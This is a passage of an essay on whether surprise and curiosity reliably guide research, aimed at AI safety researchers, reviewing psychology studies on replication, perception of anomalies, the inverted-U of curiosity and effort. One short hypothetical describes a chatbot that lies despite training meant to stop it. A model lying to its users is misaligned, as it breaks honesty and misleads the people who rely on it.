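These physics cases show that reports can be wrong more often than the people relying on them suppose, but nobody measured how surprising each answer was. Psychologists have come closer to measuring that. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) repeated 100 studies that three psychology journals had published in 2008. The teams consulted the original researchers and used the original materials where they could. Of the 97 studies that had reported a positive result, 35 gave a statistically significant result in the same direction the second time.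 If all 97 effects had been real and accurately measured, about 89 should have done so.

The project also rated how surprising each original effect was. More surprising effects replicated less often. The Spearman correlation between surprise and replication, which compares rankings on a scale from −1 to 1, was −0.24, whether replication was measured by a significant result or by the replication team's own judgment. A correlation of about that size would result if a quarter of the more surprising half of the studies replicated and nearly half of the rest did.

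The correlation is modest. The strength of the original statistical evidence predicted success better, as the original p-value had a correlation of −0.33 with a significant replication. (A p-value is the chance of seeing data at least this extreme if there were no effect, so a lower one is stronger evidence.) Surprise correlated more weakly with two other measures of success, at −0.18 and −0.11. The project also looked at many possible predictors, which makes it more likely that some would correlate with success by chance, and a single failed replication does not prove that the original effect was false.

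Still, we would expect this direction from Bayes' rule. If existing knowledge is at all reliable, the effects it makes improbable are real less often, so among effects that pass the same statistical test, a larger share of the surprising ones will be flukes. A reader who changed their view of human nature because of one of the more surprising findings would usually have relied on a result that another team could not reproduce.

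It is less clear how far this applies to a researcher's own surprises. Journals prefer novel and positive results, so the surprising findings they publish are more likely to be flukes. The odd results in a researcher's own work have not gone through this selection, so a smaller share of them could be false alarms.

### Surprises that never happen

Premise 1 is also less useful if people are not surprised when their model is wrong. In *On the Perception of Incongruity*, Bruner and Postman (1949) showed 28 students playing cards for between a hundredth of a second and a full second. They had reversed the colour of some cards with paint, to make a red six of spades, for example. Students needed an average of 28 milliseconds to identify an ordinary card and 114 milliseconds to identify a trick one. They recognised every ordinary card within 350 milliseconds, but failed to identify about a tenth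 of the trick cards even at a full second.

All but one of the students reported a trick card as an ordinary one at least once. A student shown a red six of spades might confidently report the six of spades or the six of hearts. One student called the black three of hearts the three of spades 44 times in a row. Half the students also compromised when they saw red spades or clubs, describing the colour as purple, rusty black or black in red light.

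Sixteen students became confused at some point, which never happened with ordinary cards. Some said that something was wrong with the card but could not say what. Six complained that the symbols were in the wrong position, a real clue because the spades on a card point the opposite way from the hearts. Four of these six later identified the card, and two never did. In an extra experiment with a card that showed eleven diamonds but was labelled as a fifteen, people often first doubted the number, which was the real problem, and then began to doubt the suit and colour too. These people could tell from their confusion that something was wrong, but it was a poor guide to where the fault was.

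Students needed about 360 milliseconds to recognise a trick card if it was the first card they saw, but 84 milliseconds if they had already seen two or three other trick cards. Practice with ordinary cards did not help. People notice a violation much sooner when they already know that violations of that kind occur. Researchers don't have this advantage when they look for kinds of failure that nobody has seen.

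Bruner and Postman concluded that people resist perceiving what they do not expect, but this may be wrong. FORRT's *On the Perception of Incongruity*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one later test, by Horner and Tung in 2011. It records the outcome as mixed and quotes their view that the findings do not fit the resistance interpretation. Perhaps the students were only making a reasonable guess from a glimpse. Why they made the mistake hardly matters for premise 1, because a student who sees the card as ordinary has no reason to feel surprised.

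*The role of anomalous data in knowledge acquisition* (Chinn and Brewer, 1993) lists seven ways scientists respond to data that contradict a theory, and in only one do they accept the data and change theories. Suppose a team believes that its training method stops a chatbot from lying, and an outsider publishes a conversation in which it lies. The team can ignore the conversation, reject it as a fake or the product of a careless test, or say that the method was meant only for another kind of conversation. It can admit that it has no explanation yet and promise one later. It can also accept the conversation but call it role-play, make a small adjustment to the theory, or conclude that the method doesn't work.

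The first six responses all keep the central belief, but any of them can be correct. Many readers of psychology in 2008 would have been right to reject the data. In his chat-room story, Yudkowsky accepted the report and reinterpreted it to fit his beliefs, when he should have rejected it. The list doesn't show how often people use each response wrongly.

Historians and psychologists have found examples on both sides. Trickett, Trafton and Schunn cite work by Kulkarni and Simon in which famous scientists made important discoveries by attending to surprising results. They also cite Tweney's argument that the physicist Michael Faraday did well by first looking for confirmation of an idea and trying to refute it later. Faraday's habit makes sense if early experiments are unreliable, because a scientist who drops an idea whenever an early result contradicts it will soon drop good ideas too.

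### Unexpected results in the laboratory

Famous discoveries are a biased sample of surprising results, because histories leave out the ones caused by a dirty test tube. The psychologist Kevin Dunbar avoided this bias by watching scientists at work. According to a *Wired* excerpt in the Foresight Institute's *learning from science*, he recorded laboratory meetings, interviewed researchers, and read their notebooks, grant proposals and rough drafts. The researchers mostly used established techniques, yet more than half of their data was unexpected, and in some laboratories the figure was over 75%. Times Higher Education similarly reports that more than half of the experiments mentioned in his recordings had produced unexpected results. Scientists probably talk more about experiments that went wrong, so the share among all experiments may be somewhat lower.

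If surprises are this common, each one is only weak evidence that a theory is wrong. In a laboratory where half of all results are surprising, Bayes' rule implies that a surprise can at most double the chance that a given theory is wrong, even if wrong theories always lead to surprises. Where three quarters of results are surprising, it can raise that chance by at most a third. A 10% chance would therefore rise to at most 20% in the first laboratory and about 13% in the second.

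Kevin Dunbar, who spent a year studying four molecular biology laboratories, found that laboratories have developed "fairly sophisticated structures" for dealing with the unexpected. Scientists who get an odd result usually compare it with a similar finding to work out what went wrong. According to *Kevin Dunbar*, a summary of his talk on the study, the laboratories making little progress tended to keep to close comparisons, such as explaining one result in the bacterium *E. coli* by another. A close comparison is a good way to find a fault in the method, since the other experiment probably used the same method. It is less likely to suggest that the theory is wrong, because people who work on the same organism tend to share a theory.

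Dunbar also ran an experiment, described by Global Cognition, in which students had to discover a mechanism that governs how genes behave. Their results contradicted their original hypothesis. Some students kept looking for evidence for it, and none of them found the mechanism. Others made explaining the puzzling results their new goal, and they tended to find the mechanism.

This is the best evidence here for following surprise, but it has two weaknesses. The students chose their own approach, so the better reasoners may have been more likely to choose the better one. The experiment also guaranteed that the surprise was worth following, because the starting hypothesis was wrong and the results were sound. Researchers in a real laboratory first have to find out whether this is so. *How real science labs work* (2014), a summary of Dunbar's 1995 chapter, passes on the advice to note surprising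 results and use them to generate new hypotheses. It also recommends that group members work on overlapping projects and discuss them. This would help them check surprising results, because a colleague on a related project may already know that a reagent is unreliable.

### The impossible and the merely unlikely

Surprises also differ in what they would mean if true. Lewry, Gorucu and colleagues (2023), in *Minimally counterintuitive stimuli trigger greater curiosity than merely improbable stimuli*, showed people pairs of things and asked which they would like to learn more about. Some were ordinary, like an alligator in a swamp, and some were unlikely, like an alligator under a bed in a big city. Others broke one rule of people's intuitive understanding of the world, like an alligator that can talk, or two, like one that can talk and walk through walls.

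The 77 adults chose the unlikely thing over the ordinary one 70% of the time, and the thing that broke one rule over the unlikely one 71% of the time. They chose the thing that broke two rules over the thing that broke one 55% of the time, which is not distinguishable from chance. Five-year-olds answered much like adults, and four-year-olds chose at random.

A broken rule deserves more curiosity than an unlikely event. An alligator under a bed requires an explanation, perhaps a careless owner, but it doesn't change what anyone believes about alligators. A talking alligator would show that people are wrong about animals in general, and they would have to revise many other predictions. Lewry and colleagues suggest that things that break a single rule offer the best chance to correct a mistaken theory.

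But nobody in the experiment had to decide whether the alligator existed. Outside the laboratory, a report of a talking alligator is almost certainly false, because people have very thoroughly tested the theory that alligators can't talk. If a theory has a 0.1% chance of being wrong and a report has a 2% chance of being mistaken, the report is about twenty times as likely to be wrong. So people are most curious about the observations they should doubt most. The problem is smaller in AI research, where the theories are much less well tested. A result that contradicts a researcher's understanding of how neural networks learn has a fair chance of being real, and if it is, it matters more than an odd score on one test.

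### Checking the observation first

Surprise can mislead researchers, and it can be absent when they are wrong, so they need to have useful surprises more often and get better at recognizing them. Writing down predictions should help with the first. *Predicting as a learning strategy* (Brod, 2021) reviews evidence that people who commit to a prediction are more surprised when it is wrong and pay more attention to the correct answer. It also describes an experiment by Butterfield and Metcalfe in which students answered trivia questions, said how confident they were, and then saw the right answers. On a retest five minutes later, they were more likely to have corrected the errors they had made with high confidence. So surprise can help confident people correct a mistake, if they are shown the right answer and accept it. This is easier with trivia questions than in research, where a result rarely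 comes with an answer that everyone trusts.

In the earlier example, 80 of the 260 surprises came from a wrong model. Suppose that of the other 180, 90 came from faulty reports or instruments, 45 from chance, and 45 from the researcher's lapses of attention or memory. A faulty report or instrument is then slightly more likely than a wrong model, by 90 to 80. If the researcher rereads the results and finds no lapse, the chance that the model is wrong rises from 31% to 37%. If the report and instrument also turn out to be sound, it rises to 64%. If the researcher then repeats the observation often enough to rule out chance, only a wrong model is left. Real checks miss things, so the final figure would never quite reach 100%. The first checks are often the quickest, since rereading a table takes a minute and developing a new theory may take years.

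A determined person can also use checks to put off the conclusion forever, by demanding one more replication each time. In *I defy the data*, Yudkowsky proposes that scientists be able to say openly that they disbelieve a result and are keeping their theory, and that any experiment that provokes this reaction get high priority for replication. This is better than quietly attacking the researchers who reported the result, because it commits the doubter to finding out whether the result holds. The proposal would be stronger if doubters also said, before the replication, which result would change their minds.

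Premise 1 therefore holds only in a weaker form. Surprise is a reason to check the observation as well as the model. When the physicists asked Astra where it had gone wrong, they had already decided that the error was Astra's. They found their own errors because they then examined both sets of solutions.

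## What human curiosity responds to

Premise 2 of the argument for following curiosity is that curiosity responds to faults in one's model of the world. Psychologists have tested a similar claim by giving people questions, puzzles and games and recording what they want to know. People are curious about things they don't know, but their curiosity also depends on how much they already know, how much they expect to learn, and whether they think they will need the answer. As a result, they are hardly curious about some large gaps in their understanding.

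### The half-known question

The economist George Loewenstein proposed in 1994 that curiosity comes from an information gap, the distance between what people know about a topic and what they would like to know. He compared curiosity to hunger, as Spitzer, Janz and colleagues (2023) explain in *On the interplay of curiosity, confidence, and importance in knowing information*. A little knowledge makes people want more, as a small bite of food does, and their curiosity fades as they learn enough to satisfy it. People who know nothing about a topic lack the initial knowledge that prompts this curiosity.

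Kang and colleagues tested this in 2009 with 40 trivia questions, such as which instrument was invented to sound like a human singing (the violin). People guessed each answer silently, then rated their curiosity from 1 to 7 and their confidence in the guess from 0 to 100%. They were least curious when they were sure of the answer or had no idea, and most curious in between, a pattern psychologists call an inverted U. In another experiment, people had to wait up to 25 seconds or spend a token to see an answer, and they did so more often when they were more curious. Spitzer and colleagues found the same pattern with 41 people and 20 of the original questions, and again with 38 people and new questions about COVID-19.

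The curve is hard to reconcile with premise 2. Suppose two people try to name the hottest planet. One thinks Venus and Mercury are equally likely, and the other thinks all eight planets are equally likely. The first lacks 1 bit of information and the second lacks 3, so the second has the larger gap. But the first is 50% confident in a guess and the second about 13%, so the first is probably more curious.

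In *The Curious U*, Ten, Oudeyer and colleagues (2025) reviewed seven theories of the curve and argued that all of them fit one purpose, which is to learn as much as possible in limited time. A learner with this purpose should pursue learning progress, spending each hour where it will bring the most improvement. Whether this leads them to half-known subjects depends on how the pace of learning changes with mastery. Progress in some skills is slow at first, fast in the middle and slow again near mastery. For a standard S-shaped learning curve, the rate of improvement is proportional to b(1 − b), where b is the share of the skill mastered. This is 0.25 at 50% mastery and 0.09 at both 10% and 90%, so an hour spent on a half-mastered skill brings nearly three times as much improvement as an hour on either of the others.

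In other subjects, improvement is easiest at the beginning, so the learner should choose whatever is least familiar. Ten and colleagues therefore don't claim that half-known questions are always the best to pursue. Choosing them can even trap a learner, as the noisy television does, because someone predicting coin tosses will be right about half the time however long they practice.

It is reassuring that a sensible goal can produce the curve, but this is limited evidence for these theories because psychologists had known about the curve for decades, and the people who built the theories probably had it in mind. A theory faces a harder test when it predicts that the curve will disappear.

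### The chance of needing an answer

Dubey and Griffiths (2017), in *A rational analysis of curiosity*, made such a prediction. They imagined a person who will meet some of a large number of situations again, and who earns a reward for each correct response. For each situation, p is the chance that it comes up, h is how often the person has met it before, and c is their confidence, meaning the chance that they know the right response. Confidence grows quickly at first and then more slowly:

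c = 1 − e^(−h)

Multiplying p by c for each situation and adding up the results gives the chance of responding correctly to whatever comes next. Dubey and Griffiths call this total the value of the person's knowledge. A little more experience of one situation changes only that situation's share of the total, by p times the slope of the confidence curve. The slope is e^(−h), so if people are most curious about whatever adds most to the value of their knowledge, then:

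curiosity = p · e^(−h)

Since e^(−h) equals 1 − c, the formula multiplies the chance of needing an answer by the part of the answer that the person still lacks.

The shape of the curve now depends on p. If past situations don't help predict future ones, p is constant, and curiosity falls in a straight line as confidence rises. If situations that came up often in the past are likely to come up again, p grows in proportion to h, and curiosity is proportional to h · e^(−h). This is zero when h is zero, because the person expects never to need the answer, and close to zero when h is large, because they already know it. Curiosity peaks at h = 1, where the slope, e^(−h)(1 − h), is zero and confidence is about 63%. The table gives values in arbitrary units for p = 1 and p = h.

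| Past exposure (h) | Confidence | Curiosity if need is unrelated to exposure | Curiosity if need grows with exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 39% | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 63% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 86% | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Dubey and Griffiths give the example of someone who lives in San Francisco in *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity*, a longer account of the model. They are normally more curious about the weather there than in Kakamega, a town they have never had reason to think about. If they take a job in Kakamega, they can no longer use their past to predict what they will need to know, and the unfamiliar town becomes more interesting to them than San Francisco.

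To test the model, Dubey and Griffiths recruited 298 people online, who rated Kang's 40 questions for curiosity and confidence. Participants then saw the questions again and could reveal any answer by waiting ten seconds. Finally, they took a quiz on ten of the questions, earning 8 cents for each correct answer. Before the second round, the researchers told one group that the quiz would favour questions they had felt confident about, and told the other that all 40 were equally likely to appear. They excluded 78 people who had revealed almost no answers or almost all of them, leaving 220. The first group most often revealed answers they were moderately confident of, while people in the second group revealed more answers the less confident they were. Both patterns had the shape the model predicted, and they appeared again in a later run with 303 recruits.

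The model also covers harder and easier tasks. In another experiment in the longer account, 209 people had 30 practice guesses to divide among three code-breaking games before playing one of them for a bonus. When each game was equally likely to count, they spent about 14 guesses on the medium game and 9 on the hardest. When the hardest had an 80% chance of counting, they spent about 16 on it.

These results show that people spend their time sensibly when they know what they will need. They are less convincing about curiosity as a feeling, because the quiz and the bonus paid money. In the group that expected a random quiz, each question had a one in four chance of appearing, so learning a completely unknown answer was worth 2 cents on average, which gave people a reason to wait even if they weren't curious. This isn't a problem under Dubey and Griffiths's definition, which counts any search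 for information as curiosity, whatever the motive. But people rated how curious they felt before they knew which questions the quiz would favour, so the ratings, which formed the usual inverted U in both groups, don't show whether the feeling changed once they knew.

The correlation between the fitted curve and people's curiosity ratings was only about 0.2, so confidence accounted for about 4% of the variation in their ratings. The inverted U is a real pattern in averages, but it poorly predicts how curious a particular person will be about a particular question.

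### Dangers that have never happened

If people judge what they will need by what they have met before, then in Dubey and Griffiths's model anything that has never happened has an h of 0 and a p of 0, and people will feel no curiosity about it. Dubey and Griffiths do not discuss this consequence for AI safety. It is an inference from their formula, and no experiment has tested it.

Suppose a researcher is equally likely to need to understand each of two faults in an AI system. One is a familiar fault with an h of 1, such as chatbots inventing quotations. The other has never occurred. If the formula uses the true chances of need, the researcher should be about 2.7 times as curious about the new fault, because they still have everything to learn about it. If they judge need by exposure instead, they will be curious about the invented quotations and not at all about the new fault. Their curiosity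 then won't direct them to the kind of failure that safety researchers most need to anticipate.

Severity does not help either, because the formula treats every correct response as equally valuable. Dubey and Griffiths point out that rewards could vary by situation, but multiplying even an enormous harm by a probability of zero still gives zero.

People can avoid this mistake because they can judge what they need to know without relying on experience. The person moving to Kakamega has never needed to know its weather but becomes curious about it anyway. Similarly, an argument can convince a researcher that something unprecedented is likely. Spitzer and colleagues also asked people how important it was to know each answer. When an answer seemed important, people were very curious about it even if they had no confidence in their guess, so believing that a question matters can be enough to start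 curiosity. The inverted U appeared mainly for answers that seemed unimportant.

This works only for questions that somebody has already asked. The 2025 review by Ten and colleagues points out that theories built around an ideal learner, including this one, assume a known, fixed list of things to learn. They do not explain how anyone adds a new item to the list. If nobody has imagined a danger, there is no p to estimate for it.

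People can also overestimate how much they will need to know something. Dubey and Griffiths suggest that detective series hold people's attention by imitating a situation in which it would be vital to know who the murderer is. On this model, curiosity is only as reliable as a person's beliefs about what they will need to know, so it can lead them to pursue useless information as well as overlook what they need.

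### Surprise or the prospect of learning

Surprising events usually also leave people uncertain and give them something to learn, so it is hard to tell whether surprise, uncertainty or the chance to learn makes them curious. In *Quantifying Curiosity*, Liquin, Callaway and Lombrozo designed a game to separate the three. In their first experiment, 101 adults supervised imaginary miners who dug in one of two mines and brought up either gold or rocks. On 30% of the rounds, a bandit stole any gold and left only rocks. Rocks could therefore mean that the miners had found no gold or that the bandit had stolen it. After each of 50 rounds, people rated from 0 to 100 how curious they were about whether the bandit had intervened.

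The researchers used a model of an ideal learner to calculate four measures for each round. Surprise was the distance between the result and what the learner expected, and general uncertainty was how unsure the learner was about the richness of the mine. The other two measured expected information gain, one for how much the answer would reveal about the bandit and one for how much it would reveal about the mine. The two measures of information gain together explained 32.5% of the variance in curiosity, and adding surprise and general uncertainty raised this to only 33%.

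In the first experiment, every sequence of results happened to show early on which mine was better. Liquin and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 99 other people, using sequences from an earlier study in which real players had chosen where to dig. As in the first experiment, information gain explained almost as much of the variance as all four measures together (30% compared with 31%). The experiments differed in which kind of information gain mattered more. Curiosity followed what the answer would reveal about the mine slightly more closely in the first experiment, but in the second it mostly followed what the answer would reveal about the bandit.

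In the second experiment, greater surprise went with less curiosity when surprise was considered alone, but with more curiosity once the researchers allowed for the other measures. This is probably because gold was often more surprising than rocks. When a bandit steals on 30% of rounds, a mine where the miners find gold 70% of the time delivers it only 49% of the time, and a poorer mine delivers it less often still. But gold also proves that the bandit did not come, so players who saw it had nothing left to find out about the bandit.

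This also makes the main result less impressive. Both measures of information gain are zero whenever gold appears, because the answer is already obvious. Some of the variance they explain probably comes from people not being curious in those rounds. Looking only at the rounds that ended in rocks would be a harder test. Even with the gold rounds included, about two thirds of the variance remained unexplained.

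Surprise by itself explained 15% of the variance in curiosity in the first experiment and 8% in the second, when the researchers measured it from the point of view of someone who forgets about the bandit. Information gain also explained most of this variance. Surprise may therefore be a quick clue that there is something to learn, though Liquin and colleagues warn that the measures are too closely related to support strong claims about causes. Still, surprise and curiosity will sometimes lead people to different questions, and the experiments favour following curiosity if the goal is to learn.

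### Staying with a task that cannot be learned

Expected information gain applies to a single answer. Researchers also have to decide whether to continue with a subject, and they can judge this partly by whether they are making progress. Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, studied 382 people who played a game with four families of monsters. In each round, the player picked a family, saw one of its monsters and guessed which of two foods it liked. In three of the families, a rule connected the monster's appearance to its food, and the rules varied in difficulty. In the fourth, the computer picked the food at random, so there was nothing to learn.

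After trying each family 15 times, people had 250 rounds to use as they liked. The researchers told 196 of them to learn as much as possible about all the families and to expect a test. The other 186 were free to do whatever they wanted. Those expecting a test spent 36.9% of their rounds (about 92) on the random family, which was unlearnable, and the free group spent 23.4% (about 59). Choosing blindly would have given 25%. So people following only their own interest neither avoided nor preferred the unlearnable family, while people with a goal wasted many rounds on it.

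But the people with a goal learned more overall. Of the 196, 88 mastered all three learnable families, compared with 52 of the 186 in the free group. The free group's favourite family was the easiest one, while having a goal made people try harder families, including the impossible one. This suggests that curiosity alone may not lead people to the most useful kind of difficulty.

Ten and colleagues also modelled each person's choices, using how often the person had recently guessed right and how much that rate had improved. For more than 70% of people, both numbers together predicted their choices better than either alone. Among people who preferred difficult tasks, those who followed their own progress spent less time on the random family than those who chose the families where they made the most mistakes. Of the people who followed progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared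 with 35% of the others. The researchers grouped people by the choices they had made, so the comparison doesn't prove that following progress caused the better results.

The average weight people gave to progress was close to zero, with wide variation, so it would also be a mistake to conclude that people generally seek it. Many people took account of their progress, but a good number of them seem to have moved away from families they were getting better at, which may be sensible if they thought they had learned enough.

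*Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2022) found a more consistent preference for progress. Its 55 participants guessed where each of three cartoon characters would reappear after hiding behind a hedge. They got no reward for correct guesses and could switch characters whenever they liked. They were less likely to leave a character while their guesses were improving, but the effect was small. An increase of one standard deviation in progress reduced the odds of leaving by about 12%. When they switched, they preferred the character they could expect to make more progress on, but novelty mattered more. A one-standard-deviation increase in expected progress raised the odds of choosing a character by 27%, while a one-standard-deviation increase in novelty more than doubled them. The effect of novelty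 weakened as the game went on.

None of the three characters was completely unpredictable, but people failed to improve with the one whose position varied most at random, and they liked it least. Poli and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with 64 games in which people reported their own progress, and these reports were unrelated to what they chose next. People may therefore respond to progress without being able to say how much they are making. If so, asking researchers whether a project feels productive may be a poor way to find out whether it is.

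### Telling people that a topic is useful

Telling people that a topic is useful makes them more curious about it, although many psychologists define curiosity as the desire for information that has no practical use. In *If it's important, then I'm curious*, Dubey, Griffiths and Lombrozo (2022) first asked 300 people to rate questions from a web forum where users ask for simple explanations of science. On scales from 1 to 7, each extra point of usefulness, whether to oneself or to society, went with 0.16 of a point more curiosity.

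In the second experiment, the researchers tried to change people's minds by having 240 participants read two articles, one about the biology of fruit flies and one about the biology of rats. One article said that research on its animal could greatly benefit medicine, and the other raised doubts about whether research on its animal could. Curiosity about the topic rose by 1.04 points after the favourable article and by 0.44 after the doubtful one. The difference of 0.6 points is a tenth of the scale's range. Participants then chose five of eight facts to read, and on average picked about three about the animal described as medically useful and two about the other. The favourable articles had also made people feel that they understood the topic better, which might have explained part of the effect.

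The third experiment dealt with this by using three articles about fruit flies that raised people's sense of understanding by similar amounts. One gave interesting facts about how the flies reproduce, another described their usefulness to the environment, and the third described their usefulness to medical research. Each of the 203 participants read one article. The medical article raised curiosity most. The interesting facts did not raise it by a statistically significant amount, although people rated them about as surprising as the environmental article. Only 67 people read the interesting facts, so this result doesn't prove that such facts have no effect.

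These results support the argument for curiosity in one way. If researchers become more curious about what they believe is useful, their curiosity will tend to lead them to more useful questions than random curiosity would. Explaining to researchers why a neglected problem matters would then also be an easy way to direct their curiosity towards it.

But a belief about what is useful can be wrong. In the second experiment, the articles described fruit flies as medically useful to half of the readers and as doubtful to the other half. The flies were equally useful in both cases, so the readers' curiosity followed what the articles told them. This is a problem for Garrabrant, Demski and Olah, who value curiosity partly as protection against a mistaken picture of the danger from AI. If the field's opinion of what is useful shapes what its members find interesting, their curiosity will share some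 of that opinion's mistakes and be less able to correct them.

### From trivia to research

All of this evidence comes from people doing short tasks, mostly online and for a dollar or two. These tasks differ from research in important ways. Participants are given trivia questions with known answers, which they can see within half a minute, while researchers have to find their own questions, and those may have no answer. Dubey and Griffiths acknowledge that trivia and games elicit only a limited part of curiosity, and that their ways of changing curiosity were artificial.

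The difference in timescale is probably the most serious. Ten and colleagues point out that laboratory studies mostly use brief, unrelated questions, while people outside the laboratory investigate the same subject for much longer. They tried to correct this with their own game, but it took less than an hour, and players could see within 15 guesses whether they were improving. They suggest that attention to progress may matter more in real science, where many problems are hard or impossible. Progress is also harder to judge there. The 2025 review notes that a learner who compares results over a short period will mostly see noise, while one who waits for a clear trend uses up time.

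We can therefore infer very little about research from the sizes of these effects. There is no reason to expect information gain to explain 30% of the variation in what AI researchers find interesting. The general pattern is more likely to carry over, because in several quite different tasks curiosity appears to depend both on whether people expect to learn something and on whether they think they will need it. This gives some support to premise 2 and to the weak conclusion that curiosity is evidence about where to work. It does not support the strong conclusion, because the same pattern implies that people will have little curiosity about questions they think they will never need to answer.

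The usefulness experiments come closest to a researcher's situation because they concern scientific topics, but they measured ordinary readers' interest a few minutes after they read a short article. In a closer test, AI safety researchers would rate their curiosity about a list of open problems, and other people would judge some years later which problems had mattered.

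## Beauty, ease and popularity as causes of interest

People can be curious about a question for reasons unrelated to how much its answer matters, such as disliking suspense, noticing that many other people want to know, or finding a possible answer elegant. Premise 2 fails to the extent that researchers' curiosity has causes like these. Researchers will then be curious about some questions that don't matter (false alarms) and, if important questions are unpopular or ugly, will fail to be curious about some that do (misses). But researchers also choose questions based on cost, available tools and their own careers, so something can affect what they work on without affecting what they are curious about.

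### Paying for useless answers

Non-instrumental information is information that cannot improve any decision of the person who seeks it. To test whether people would pay for it, Bennett and colleagues had 40 people play a long series of lotteries, each with an even chance of winning 20 cents. Before each result, players chose one of two sets of five cards and watched the cards turn over one at a time for 18 seconds. In one set, a majority of black cards meant a win and a majority of red cards meant a loss, while the colours in the other set were unrelated to the result. The informative set cost 0, 1, 3 or 5 cents, deducted from any winnings, and choosing it did not affect the result.

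The players chose the informative cards 44% of the time across all four prices and gave up 2.9% of their available winnings to see them, though someone who cared only about money would never have paid. Always choosing them would have cost about 11% if the four prices were equally common. The players' interest did not fade during the experiment. They differed a lot in how often they paid, and for 37 of the 40, the best explanation was that they disliked uncertainty more the longer it lasted, so they seem to have been paying for relief from not knowing.

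*Metacognition of curiosity* (Kim, Sakaki and Murayama, 2023) describes a 2020 experiment by Lau and colleagues in which people risked an electric shock to satisfy their curiosity or to get food. In both cases, choosing to take the risk was associated with activity in a part of the brain involved in wanting things, and people can want things without enjoying them.

In *Counterfactual curiosity in real decisions*, Bogani, Tentori and colleagues (2024) studied curiosity about answers that came too late to be useful. In their first experiment, 181 people drew a card from one of two identical decks, won or lost 10 pence, and could then look at the card they would have drawn from the other deck. They looked 51% of the time, and more often after a loss (56%) than after a win (47%). Looking was free, so this shows only mild interest, but regret seems to have contributed to it.

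Curiosity also depends on whether the news is likely to be good. In *Curiosity or savouring?*, van Lieshout, Traast and colleagues (2021) asked people how curious they were about the results of lotteries. People were more curious when the result was more uncertain, as premise 2 suggests, but they were also more curious about how much they had won than about how much they had lost. If safety researchers have the same preference, they will be more curious about whether a new method works than about whether a system is dangerous. This is only a guess, because the people in the study could not influence the results, and van Lieshout and colleagues point to other studies in which people who could affect their payoffs explored more when facing losses.

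People underestimate how much useless information will tempt them. Kim and colleagues had 243 people play a card game in which they could spend points to see a card up to five seconds early. Before each block of eight cards, players predicted how often they would do this, or in one version how often someone like them would. On average, the predictions were 6.6 percentage points too low, and players kept making this mistake despite having up to 18 blocks to learn from it. In a second experiment with 336 people, those who made no prediction looked early more often than those who did, so writing down a prediction may restrain people slightly. A researcher who plans to spend only a little time on an amusing side question might make the same mistake, although a card game is weak evidence for that.

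A general appetite for information can still be useful. Bennett and colleagues suggest that it makes people explore, which helps when they can't tell in advance what they will need to know. But these experiments show that people can badly want an answer that has no use, so how much they want it is poor evidence of its value.

### Questions that other people like

People are less curious about a question if they think few other people are interested. Dubey, Mehta and Lombrozo (2021), in *Curiosity Is Contagious*, took 50 questions from a web forum about science and gave them made-up numbers of up-votes, which forum members use to show that they like a question. In the first experiment, 300 people each saw the topics of ten questions, such as digestion, but not the questions. Five topics, picked at random, had about 2,400 votes each and the other five had about 24. On a scale from 0 to 6, people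 were 1.23 points more curious about the popular topics. They could then choose five questions to read with their answers, and 64% of their choices were popular.

The effect was smaller when people could judge the questions for themselves. In the second experiment, 297 people saw the full questions with vote counts, and the difference in curiosity between popular and unpopular questions fell to 0.46 points. Another 295 people saw either no number or a post number, which was as large as the vote counts but unrelated to popularity. Post numbers had no effect. Compared with these 295 people, those who saw votes were 0.37 points less curious about the unpopular questions, but no more curious about the popular ones. Raising the high vote counts to about 24,000 did not change this pattern.

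If researchers react the same way, they will find a neglected question duller because others neglect it, and will be less likely to work on it. This could happen even if nobody ever had a good reason to avoid the question.

It is often reasonable to take account of what others find interesting. In the first experiment, participants had not read the full questions but believed that the voters had. In the second, participants also rated how useful each answer would be, and they rated answers to popular questions as more useful. Perceived usefulness predicted their curiosity better than anything else Dubey and colleagues measured. This fits the earlier finding that people become more curious about a topic when they read that it is useful. But popularity is weaker evidence when the people who made a question popular were also following each other. If twenty researchers are excited about a problem,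 they may have made far fewer than twenty separate judgments about it.

### Effort and the choice to pursue a question

Researchers are sometimes compared to someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. If people are more curious about questions that are easier to answer, curious researchers will tend to overlook hard problems. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* (Liquin, 2026) tested part of this claim in three experiments with 419 people by varying how much work it took to see the answer to a trivia question.

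In the first experiment, 82 students read 40 questions. Each question came with a notice that they would have to press a key either 15 or 60 times to see the answer, which took about 3 or 12 seconds. The students rated their curiosity from 1 to 7 before they started pressing.

In the second experiment, 174 people recruited online had to press keys to reveal each answer. Each answer had five letters, and each letter took 3 or 12 key presses. People rated their curiosity after revealing the first letter, having experienced some of the effort. About half of them then had to reveal the rest, while the others could skip to the next question.

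In the third, 163 students had nine seconds to find a word hidden in a grid of letters, and saw the answer only if they succeeded. They knew beforehand whether more than 70% or fewer than 30% of earlier participants had solved the puzzle in time. Again, about half of the students could skip puzzles. Students solved 95% of the easy puzzles they tried and 42% of the hard ones.

| Group | Curiosity, easy | Curiosity, hard | Pursued, easy | Pursued, hard |
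|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, no choice | 3.53 | 3.56 | – | – |
| Experiment 2, no choice | 4.36 | 4.20 | – | – |
| Experiment 2, free to skip | 3.49 | 3.43 | 4.87 of 10 | 4.08 of 10 |
| Experiment 3, no choice | 4.18 | 4.17 | – | – |
| Experiment 3, free to skip | 4.08 | 3.95 | 9.08 of 10 | 8.03 of 10 |

People pursued fewer answers when the work was harder, but they said they were about equally curious. The one exception was the second experiment, where people who had no choice were slightly more curious about the answers that were easier to get. This difference disappeared when Liquin left out the trials on which people gave the highest confidence rating. People who were already very confident of the answer may have wanted a quick confirmation that they were right.

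In the second experiment, people who were free to skip pursued 5% of the answers they rated lowest for curiosity and 83% of those they rated highest. So curiosity and effort both influenced which answers people pursued, but effort had little or no influence on curiosity.

This is evidence against the claim that curiosity follows tractability. People may pick easy questions to avoid effort, even when they are just as curious about the hard ones. Many studies measure curiosity by what people choose to look at or wait for, so a dislike of effort can look like a lack of curiosity. In the monster game described earlier, players who were free to do what they liked favoured the easiest family, but this doesn't prove that they were most curious about it.

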